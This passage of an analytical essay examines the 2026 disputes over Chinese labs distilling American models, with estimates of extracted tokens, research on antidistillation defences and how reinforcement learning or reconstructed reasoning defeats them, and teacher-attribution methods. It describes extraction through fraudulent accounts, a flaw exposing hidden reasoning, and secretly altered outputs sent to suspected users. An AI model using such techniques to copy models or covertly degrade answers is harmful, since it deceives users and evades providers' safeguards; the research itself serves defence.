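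Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued the opposite. According to Lambert and Brand, he says reinforcement learning makes a strong teacher more valuable because the teacher can grade the student's attempts. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so using a frontier model to grade them would be far too expensive and slow.

The cost may be less of an obstacle than Lambert suggests. Grading 30 million attempts of 30,000 tokens each means reading 900 billion tokens, which would cost $2.7 million at Sonnet's price. The strongest models cost more and long tasks produce longer transcripts, but a company that trains very large models could pay several times that. Speed is a better objection, since training would have to wait for a model on someone else's servers. A follower could also collect a limited number of the teacher's grades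 and train its own grader on them, as Cui and colleagues did with GPT-4's scores. So Thompson could be right that grading matters, even if Lambert is right that nobody sends every attempt to a frontier model.

### The accusations

OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had been raising concerns privately since soon after R1 came out. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters.

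Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies gained access through resellers and false accounts.

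According to Anthropic, the three companies wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax collected examples of coding and tool use. Moonshot wanted those plus data analysis and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria and write out the reasoning behind completed answers. Anthropic also says that some users of these methods have the teacher invent tens of thousands of tasks for the student's reinforcement learning.

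When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax may have thought the newest model was the best teacher, although in earlier experiments the strongest teacher often was not. It may also have wanted the newest model for writing its own software, which American agencies later said it used Claude to do.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter reported by Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The company said that Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the letter was dated 10 June, went to two US senators and named people linked to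 Qwen, Alibaba's AI lab.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory covering six companies. Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described activity the company had disrupted since December 2025. According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, the 154-page report covered seven Chinese companies and alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been sending their own users' sensitive data to Claude. China's internet regulator began investigating both companies. If the allegation is true, some of the prompts sent to Claude came from real users, as they had for Vicuna.

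On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to parts of the activity but offered no hard evidence.

These accounts differ in how much they explain. Anthropic says it used network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check any of this, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Even a perfect log of a company's requests would not show which outputs went into training, or whether they helped.

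### How much text this was

Developers measure training data in tokens, but Anthropic counted exchanges, so Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Anthropic's count of 16.4 million exchanges gives 164 to 410 billion on the same assumption. Lambert compares his estimate with the 20 billion tokens in the fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, and thinks a set ten times that size would be reasonable. On these figures, the two companies collected 8 to 20 times as many tokens as Olmo 3's set contained.

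However, Lambert's assumption may lead to counting the same text many times. In the example above, each of the 30 requests contained the whole session so far, an average of 15,500 tokens, of which only 1,000 were new. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it counts each request as an exchange. If it does, 16.4 million exchanges would amount to about 547,000 transcripts and 16.4 billion tokens of distinct text. The table shows how this changes the estimate.

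| Accused company | Exchanges alleged | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 per exchange | Tokens if each adds 1,000 new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.15 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 3.4 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 13 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 28.8 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, for comparison | – | 20 billion | 20 billion |

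The true figures probably lie between the two columns, since not every exchange was part of a long session. Even by the last column's figures, Alibaba would have more data than Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set, and MiniMax about two-thirds as much, before discarding bad examples. So Lambert is right that the volume could matter for the later stages of training.

Lambert says DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are barely enough for a serious experiment and expects them to have had a negligible effect on its next model. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect, as Lambert also says. Muennighoff and colleagues got a large gain in maths from a thousand well-chosen traces. A few examples can help a developer a lot if it lacks examples of some skill, while millions may add almost nothing if it already has a working training process for that skill. Lambert and Brand say they don't know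 whether training an Olmo model on unlimited reasoning traces from Claude or Gemini would make it smarter.

### The advisory's dates

The boldest official claim is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. Based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, they call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

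Billions of tokens is a small amount for this kind of training. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek generated with its own model to train the models it distilled from R1 come to about 4.3 billion tokens.

Some of the agencies' details are also hard to reconcile with the calendar. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the model that R1 was built from. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Eight of the twelve came out later than R1:

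| Model the agencies list as a source for R1 and V3 | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash previews | March to April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI did not use. If these are GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, the first came out before R1 and the second after. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also fall outside the agencies' own period, which ends in mid-2025.

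DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the whole series. That would explain most of the list, but on that reading the list would no longer support the claim that American models produced the R1 that surprised the industry in January 2025. The only listed models that were certainly available by then, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were not reasoning models. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for R1 and the model whose hidden reasoning OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting.

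The agencies' list for Moonshot also counts Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana separately, although the second is a nickname for the first. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence lets others build on it freely. These entries don't disprove the campaigns, but they suggest that the agencies compiled their lists from records of which models the companies had used, without checking which ones could have contributed to which product.

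The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because, they say, it leaves out the data DeepSeek took from American models. Adding the price of that data would hardly change the figure. At the upper end of Lambert's assumption, the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek contain 3.75 billion tokens, which would cost about $56,000 even if all were billed at Sonnet's rate for output. The $5.6 million does leave out much larger costs, such as DeepSeek's earlier experiments and, if the accusation is right, what an American company spent to build the teacher.

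### Kimi K3

The sharpest dispute concerns Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026 and promised to release with open weights. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in blind tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see, preferred it to every leading American model, including Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time.

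Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). His April memo had already named China over such campaigns (ASIS, *Distillation AI Systems*). Researchers quickly pointed out the lack of evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). In September the three agencies repeated the charge, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

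Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, defended the company on timing, joking that it must have set a world record because Fable 5 came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* counts 37 days between the two releases, which puts Fable 5's debut on 9 June. Both dates can be right, because eWeek reports that restrictions on Fable 5 began on 12 June, and Xia may have been counting from the model's return. In that case, Fable 5 was available for about three days in June and 15 in July.

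Eighteen days is far too short to train a base model of K3's size. It is long enough for fine-tuning. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters at a time as R1 does, about 5.5%, then a fine-tuning set as large as Olmo 3's needs

$$6\times(1.54\times10^{11})\times(2\times10^{10})\approx1.9\times10^{22}$$

operations. A thousand H100 chips, each running at about a third of its peak speed, could finish in 15 hours. The obstacle is what normally comes next. Developers fine-tune a model before the long run of reinforcement learning, so Fable 5's outputs could have shaped that run only if Moonshot had completed all of it in what was left of the 18 days. Moonshot could still have added Fable 5 data at the very end, or used the model to grade or filter other material, but either would probably have had a modest effect.

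The other evidence comes from K3's answers. ignacyr writes that people have compared different models' answers to the same prompts, and considers it plausible but unconfirmed that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs. Brand says that models learn to call themselves Claude in supervised fine-tuning, which shapes their manner and personality, while their strongest abilities come from reinforcement learning. A resemblance to Claude would be decent evidence that K3 trained on text from some version of Claude, but not that the text came from Fable 5. A base model can also pick up such text from the web, as DeepSeek said its own had done with answers from OpenAI's models. If Anthropic's February figures are right, Moonshot had collected 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models months before Fable 5 existed, and those are a likelier source than Fable 5.

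### China's replies

China's Ministry of Commerce responded soon after Kratsios. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, published in translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a spokesperson calls the accusations baseless and a double standard. The spokesperson also says that American companies have distilled Chinese models and points to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. As K3 shows, a short interval is a good argument against copying the newest model but not against copying the one before it.

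The ministry repeated its position after the September advisory. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral, commonly used technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. At private meetings in Chengdu in July, however, Chinese officials had told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitments, according to an American official quoted by Reuters.

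Training on the outputs of US models is an open and fairly ordinary practice in China, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them and built 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and score training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several agents could share a programming problem, then training a smaller model on the plans.

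These projects are small compared with the campaigns Anthropic alleges, and GPT-4o was almost two years old when the last paper appeared. They show that Chinese developers openly train on American models' outputs, but they can't show that the practice explains China's progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told the agency it was one factor among several, including engineering, algorithms and model design.

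### A shortage of data

Kevin Xu, who visited most of China's leading AI companies in 2026, argues in Interconnected that the accused companies were short of good data. American developers buy such data from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay programmers and consultants to write and grade examples. China had no comparable industry, and one team told Xu's group that the Chinese suppliers it had tried were a waste of time. If Xu is right, Chinese developers were skipping the same human work that Stanford's students skipped with Alpaca, though by then the work required much more skill.

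Xu thinks this explains why Anthropic's February post named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. All three are independent, whereas the labs inside Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw on data from the rest of their companies. But Anthropic also accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had seen, which counts against that part of the explanation. The shortage could still be real, because a shopping company's records of purchases and customer service questions contain few examples of an agent repairing software. The agencies say that software engineering was one of the skills Alibaba took from American models.

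Lambert adds another motive, a shortage of chips. A company with money but too few chips can pay for access to another company's model and have the data generated on that company's chips. Lambert's own team needed millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, as well as donated cloud services, to make synthetic data for Olmo 3.

The data shortage may not last. Xu considers it a much easier problem than making advanced chips, because a data business has low margins but needs little to start. On a visit, Lambert and Brand were surprised by how little outside data the labs used. By July, three months later, they were hearing of new Chinese data companies and of developers that wanted to buy from these companies. Brand warned against relying too heavily on what the labs had told him and Lambert.

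### Learning from Chinese models

Western developers also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Guha and colleagues built OpenThoughts on traces from R1 and QwQ-32B, and Lambert says that the best open fine-tuning data for reasoning still comes from QwQ-32B. The dispute is partly about permission, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to distil it, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

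Many Western companies go further and start from a Chinese model's parameters. Lambert and Brand say that companies adapting open models to specialist tasks have mostly used Qwen and Z.ai's GLM. These companies inherit everything the model has learned, including anything from Claude or GPT. China's commerce ministry notes that nearly 200 American startups urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

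This openness makes it possible to test the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. Anyone can run GLM and collect its outputs, including its reasoning, without using false accounts. Lambert and Brand argue that if copied outputs were enough, everyone could easily catch up with GLM or K3, but nobody has done so by fine-tuning alone. The test is imperfect because few open developers outside China have the chips or staff for the reinforcement learning that follows fine-tuning. Lambert says people training models at American companies have told him how hard it is to beat the Chinese models on those companies' internal tests.

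## 2024 to 2026: hidden reasoning, altered outputs and restricted access

The American companies first relied on contracts to stop customers from training rival models on the companies' outputs. In 2024 they also began to limit what customers could see.

### What the contract covers

OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) already banned the use of its models' output to develop competing models, and the same rule had stopped Databricks' customers from using the first Dolly commercially. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) keep the ban and also forbid extracting output automatically or bypassing limits on use. Business customers have some exceptions.

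OpenAI also assigns ownership of the output to the user. A company that trains a rival model on ChatGPT's answers breaks its contract with OpenAI, but it owns the text it uses. OpenAI's simplest remedy is to close the account. The contract binds only people who accept it, and someone who downloads conversations that other users have published may never have accepted it. LMSYS got Vicuna's training data from a website where users published their conversations.

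### Hiding the reasoning

On a single try, o1 solved 74.4% of the AIME 2024 problems and GPT-4o solved 9.3%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. The steps that made the difference were in o1's reasoning, which gave OpenAI something more valuable to protect than before. OpenAI showed users only a model-written summary of that reasoning.

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison quotes OpenAI's reasons for hiding the models' raw reasoning from users, which included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring that reasoning. OpenAI also did not want users to see reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean keeping rivals from training on the reasoning. As a developer who builds on these models, he disliked the decision.

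Other companies also began to hide their models' reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues had been able to collect it from Google's model, but Google later switched to summaries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has summarised reasoning since Claude 4. Many companies have also stopped returning token probabilities, which distillation in the 2015 sense requires. Since Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic has not let customers write the opening words of Claude's reply.

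### What a summary gives away

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested how much a student can learn from what the companies still return. Their student was the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model, and they tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They trained the student on questions with bare answers, then on the summarised reasoning of three commercial models. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment in the paper, in which the student learned from the full reasoning traces of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model.

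| Training data | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and bare answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Summaries from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Summaries from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |
| Full traces from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model | 57 | 15.2 |

On GSM8K the summaries did nearly as well as the full traces. The teachers differ, though, so the last row is only a rough guide. On MATH the summaries beat bare answers by one to five points, a much weaker result. Some of the GSM8K gain probably comes from learning the answer format. A modern base model that solves fewer than 1% of school maths problems is likely failing to present its answers as the test expects, and a few thousand worked examples would correct that.

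Bare answers teach so little on GSM8K because each is a single number, with none of the intermediate steps that a summary contains.

### Altering the outputs

A company could instead return full reasoning that is worse for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known method. The company can't know which student model will train on its outputs, so it uses a small proxy model as a stand-in and works out which tokens would harm the proxy in training.

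For each possible next token, the quantity of interest is how much one training step on that token would raise the proxy's loss on a chosen task, such as maths. Computing this separately for a whole vocabulary would be far too slow, so Savani and colleagues use a shortcut. They make a second copy of the proxy and move its parameters $\theta_P$ a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in the direction $g$ that makes it worse at the task. They then compare the two copies' probabilities:

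$$\widehat\Delta(\cdot)=\frac{\log p(\cdot\mid\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(\cdot\mid\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

A token that the damaged copy finds more likely than the original does is one that would push a student towards the damage. The teacher, with parameters $\theta_T$, then draws its next token from

$$\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(\cdot\mid\theta_T)+\lambda\widehat\Delta(\cdot)\Big)$$

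where $\tau$ is the temperature, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, at a temperature of 1, and the added term is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The probabilities become 0.46 and 0.54, so the teacher now picks its second choice more often than its first.

Honest users receive the same altered text. Savani and colleagues pushed the student's accuracy below its level before distillation while the teacher still got 70% of problems right. Making the teacher's sampling more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. But the unaltered teacher solves about 87% of GSM8K problems, so a drop to 70% is a large loss. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement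 Learning*, think that even a 10% relative drop would probably be too much for a company to accept.

The method also slows the teacher down. Allouah and colleagues found that generation took 2.9 times as long as normal on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on MATH. The method is also hard to calibrate. When they replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with one half its size and kept the strength unchanged, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%.

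Altering a teacher's outputs can make its reasoning useless to readers. When Allouah and colleagues asked an altered teacher how many seats would stay empty on a plane, it repeated the word "raid" and restated the question without solving it. Later methods try to limit this harm. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of a trace, and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) requires the teacher to stay accurate and its reasoning to stay fluent and usable.

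*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting the teacher's reasoning after it has finished, which leaves its answers intact. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, this cut a student's accuracy to about 10%, near guessing. On GSM8K the reported student accuracy fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose slightly. These accuracy figures don't show how much of the reasoning was left. When Allouah and colleagues examined the published GSM8K data, they found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. The method had mostly deleted the reasoning, so users would be no better off than if the trace were hidden.

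### When the student's developer adapts

Researchers had tested these defences on a developer who trains on every collected trace equally. Allouah and colleagues argue that a real one would give more weight to the useful traces. They describe the contest as a game:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{eff}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

Here $v(x,y)$ is how much an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ helps the student. The teacher's owner chooses the released model $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ to make $v$ small, but has to keep it close to the original model or it will serve customers worse. The student's developer chooses $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, the mixture of traces that the student effectively trains on. The developer can favour some released traces over others, but can't create new ones.

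The same game suggests a cheaper defence, which Allouah and colleagues call Product-of-Experts. The teacher mixes its own token probabilities with a proxy student's:

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)^{1-\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the proxy's share. The teacher then avoids text that only a stronger model would write, which is where a student has most to learn. The method needs no training step on the proxy, and in ratings by another model its traces were easier to check than those from antidistillation sampling.

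The next table gives the accuracy of a student trained on all traces equally ("equal" columns) and of one whose developer favoured the useful traces ("adapted" columns).

| Defence | Test | Teacher (%) | Student, equal (%) | Student, adapted (%) | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GSM8K | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | GSM8K | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | GSM8K | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
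| None | MATH | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | MATH | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | MATH | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling seemed to lower the student's accuracy on GSM8K by 23 points. When the developer training the student adapted, it lowered the student's and the teacher's accuracy by about five points each, so honest users lost about as much accuracy as the student did. Allouah and colleagues treat these results as a lower bound on what leaks, because their adapting developer did not send further questions or rewrite anything.

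Libon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by varying their assumptions about how many requests the student's developer can send, how many distinct prompts it has, and what the company's interface allows. Simple cleaning of the collected text raised student accuracy well above the originally reported figure. They warn that a defence without stated assumptions can mislead lawyers and policymakers who rely on it.

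Reinforcement learning weakens the defences further. Guo and colleagues expected it to help when added after distillation, but had not tested this. Javaheri and colleagues did, using models of up to 3 billion parameters on maths problems, and found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. Reinforcement learning alone usually beat distillation alone, the opposite of DeepSeek's result at 32 billion parameters. Different teachers may explain this, since DeepSeek's students learned from R1 and most of Javaheri's learned from a 14-billion-parameter model.

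Javaheri and colleagues then distilled half-billion-parameter students from a teacher whose outputs they had altered at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. The altered outputs hurt the students immediately after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings almost caught up with a student of the unaltered teacher. Only the strongest setting, which had also removed most of the teacher's accuracy, did lasting harm.

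The reason is that reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success to build on. If a student solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 0.16%. If training on poor traces raises its rate to once in 50, that chance rises to 28%, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further. The student would still look weak on an ordinary test, where it gets one attempt per problem.

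Javaheri and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on reasoning that they had approximately rebuilt from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, it did about as well as one trained on those models' full reasoning, which they had obtained through a flaw that Panfilov and others had described earlier. Google had closed that flaw in Gemini, so they could not make the same comparison for its models. Javaheri and colleagues disclosed the results to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing. The experiments covered only maths and small student models, so it remains unclear how well showing only summaries prevents others from copying a frontier model's skill at long coding tasks.

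### Keeping the answer and replacing the reasoning

If summaries reveal so much, a follower might not need any of the teacher's reasoning. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a model to write reasoning that leads to a given answer, in the style of Alibaba's Qwen models. The student was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model. Each version of the student trained on 5,000 examples built from the same prompts, which came from a public collection of coding sessions with Claude Fable 5. The scores are percentages of problems solved on two programming tests.

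| Who wrote the reasoning | Who wrote the answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| Wang's generator | Fable 5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Wang's generator | GPT-6.1 SOL | 59.1 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |
| An earlier reconstruction method | GPT-6.1 SOL | 3.7 | 6.6 |

On three tests of general knowledge, all five versions scored within 1.6 points of each other. In coding, replacing Fable 5's reasoning improved both scores. This fits the earlier findings that student models learn less from traces in an unfamiliar style and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a disappointing teacher.

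The size of the improvement is much less certain. Wang ran each version once, and the gain on HumanEval+ was six problems. The version trained on Fable 5's own reasoning scored 66.5 partway through training, 33.5 later and 64.6 at the end, and at one checkpoint it led the version trained on generated reasoning by ten points. The gain on MBPP+ is more certain because it held at all five checkpoints. It is also unclear whether the public sessions contained Fable 5's full reasoning. Anthropic normally returns summaries, so if the sessions contained what the interface returns, Wang compared generated reasoning with summaries.

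Wang describes the method as legal because the reasoning generator learned only from Qwen. But the student still trained on Fable 5's answers, and Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit training competing models on their outputs, as Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. Both bans apply whether or not the output contains reasoning.

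Training on reconstructed reasoning probably works better when the answer reveals more of the solution. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a small model to write its own working from known answers, without a stronger teacher. On hard arithmetic puzzles whose answer is a whole formula, learning from this working raised the original model's success on a single try from 8% to 19%. The gains were smaller on GSM8K, where the answer is one number. A finished program, like a formula, shows most of the solution, so hiding the reasoning may protect a model's coding skill less than its ability to solve problems with short answers.

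### Tracing a student to its teacher

A company that can't prevent copying might still want to prove that it happened. Jang and colleagues' method needs only text from the suspected student and from a set of candidate teachers. It replaces each word with a part-of-speech tag, counts sequences of three to five tags, and uses the counts to profile each candidate's sentence structure. It then measures the distance $\delta_i(S,T)$ between the student $S$ and the candidate $T$ on each prompt $i$.

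Raw distance is misleading, because some models write in a way that resembles everyone. The method therefore subtracts $\mu_i(T)$, the average distance of the other candidates from $T$ on that prompt, and divides by $\sigma(T)$, the spread of those distances:

$$Z(S,T)=\frac{1}{\sigma(T)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)\big]$$

If the student's average distance from a candidate is 0.30, the other candidates average 0.40 and the spread is 0.05, the score is −2. The candidate with the lowest score is the most likely teacher, but the result is inconclusive if the second-lowest score is too close.

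Jang and colleagues tested the method on twelve public models that other groups had built from two of DeepSeek's distilled students, mostly by reinforcement learning. It traced all twelve to R1 and didn't link the two original Qwen base models to R1. In a separate test on 19 small students straight after distillation, it identified the teacher for 18 with maths data and 15 with conversation data. When the researchers took the true teacher off the list, it didn't identify any other model as the teacher.

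This would be useful evidence in the dispute over Chinese models, but the method's accuracy drops sharply when the candidates include closely related models. It would be hard to tell, for example, whether Kimi K3 had learned from Claude Fable 5 or an older Claude. Further fine-tuning can also erase the trace, so finding none doesn't prove that a developer didn't train on another model's outputs. The researchers say attribution should not count as conclusive evidence without other proof of where the data came from.

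### Watching accounts and refusing subjects

The White House memo of April 2026 put distillation on the policy agenda. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI went further and recommended that American companies look for suspicious accounts, "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, and share information among model developers, cloud companies and resellers. Suspicious accounts include new ones that immediately use the maximum allowed and subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce.

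Altering answers only for suspects avoids most of the drawbacks of antidistillation sampling, but makes detection errors more serious. If a company with ten million honest accounts wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would send worse answers to 10,000 customers without telling them. For comparison, Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February. The agencies also say the accused companies already check their collected data for such countermeasures.

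Anthropic seems to have tried something similar. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One feature silently added invented tools to Claude's instructions, so a student trained on those sessions could learn to call tools that don't exist. Another summarised Claude's reasoning between steps.

Javaheri and colleagues believe current systems mostly detect distillation campaigns in hindsight, partly because distillers spread their requests over many accounts and places. They think patterns across many requests are the most promising thing to monitor, because a single request from a distiller looks like anyone else's. For example, a mathematician and a rival developer may both ask for the same proof.

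A company can also block its model from answering questions on a whole subject. Anthropic did this for cybersecurity with Claude Fable 5, and says the safeguards stopped a rival developer's attempt to use the model to improve its own model's hacking skills. Javaheri and colleagues consider this a sensible trade-off in a dangerous field. Anthropic could hardly do the same for ordinary programming, the skill the accused companies wanted most, because its customers pay for it.

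## 2026 estimates: how much catch-up time is saved

Every defence described above lets some copying through, so its value to an American developer depends on how much time copying saves a follower. Nobody has measured this directly. The estimates published in 2026 differ mainly over which parts of a follower's work a stronger model can shorten.

### The stages of catching up

A follower that wants to match a new capability has to notice it, gather training data, find a recipe that works on its own base model, run reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, test the result and release it. The table gives two illustrative cases. The durations in weeks are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not figures from any developer's records. In the first case the follower fine-tunes a chat assistant, as Stanford did with Alpaca. In the second it builds an agent for long programming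 tasks. Both cases assume that people write the training data.

| Stage | Chat assistant (weeks) | Programming agent (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the capability | 0 | 1 |
| Gathering data | 8 | 8 |
| Finding a recipe | 1 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning on own attempts | 0 | 10 |
| Testing | 0.5 | 2 |
| Release | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 30 |

Now suppose a teacher model writes the data in one week instead of eight. If $d$ is the time that data takes without a teacher, $d'$ the time with one and $L$ the whole project, then

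$$\text{share of time saved}=\frac{d-d'}{L}$$

With a teacher model, the chat assistant takes 3 weeks instead of 10, a saving of 70%, and the agent takes 23 weeks instead of 30, a saving of 23%. The teacher saves 7 weeks in both cases, but the agent's other stages take much longer, so even instant data would save its developer only 27%.

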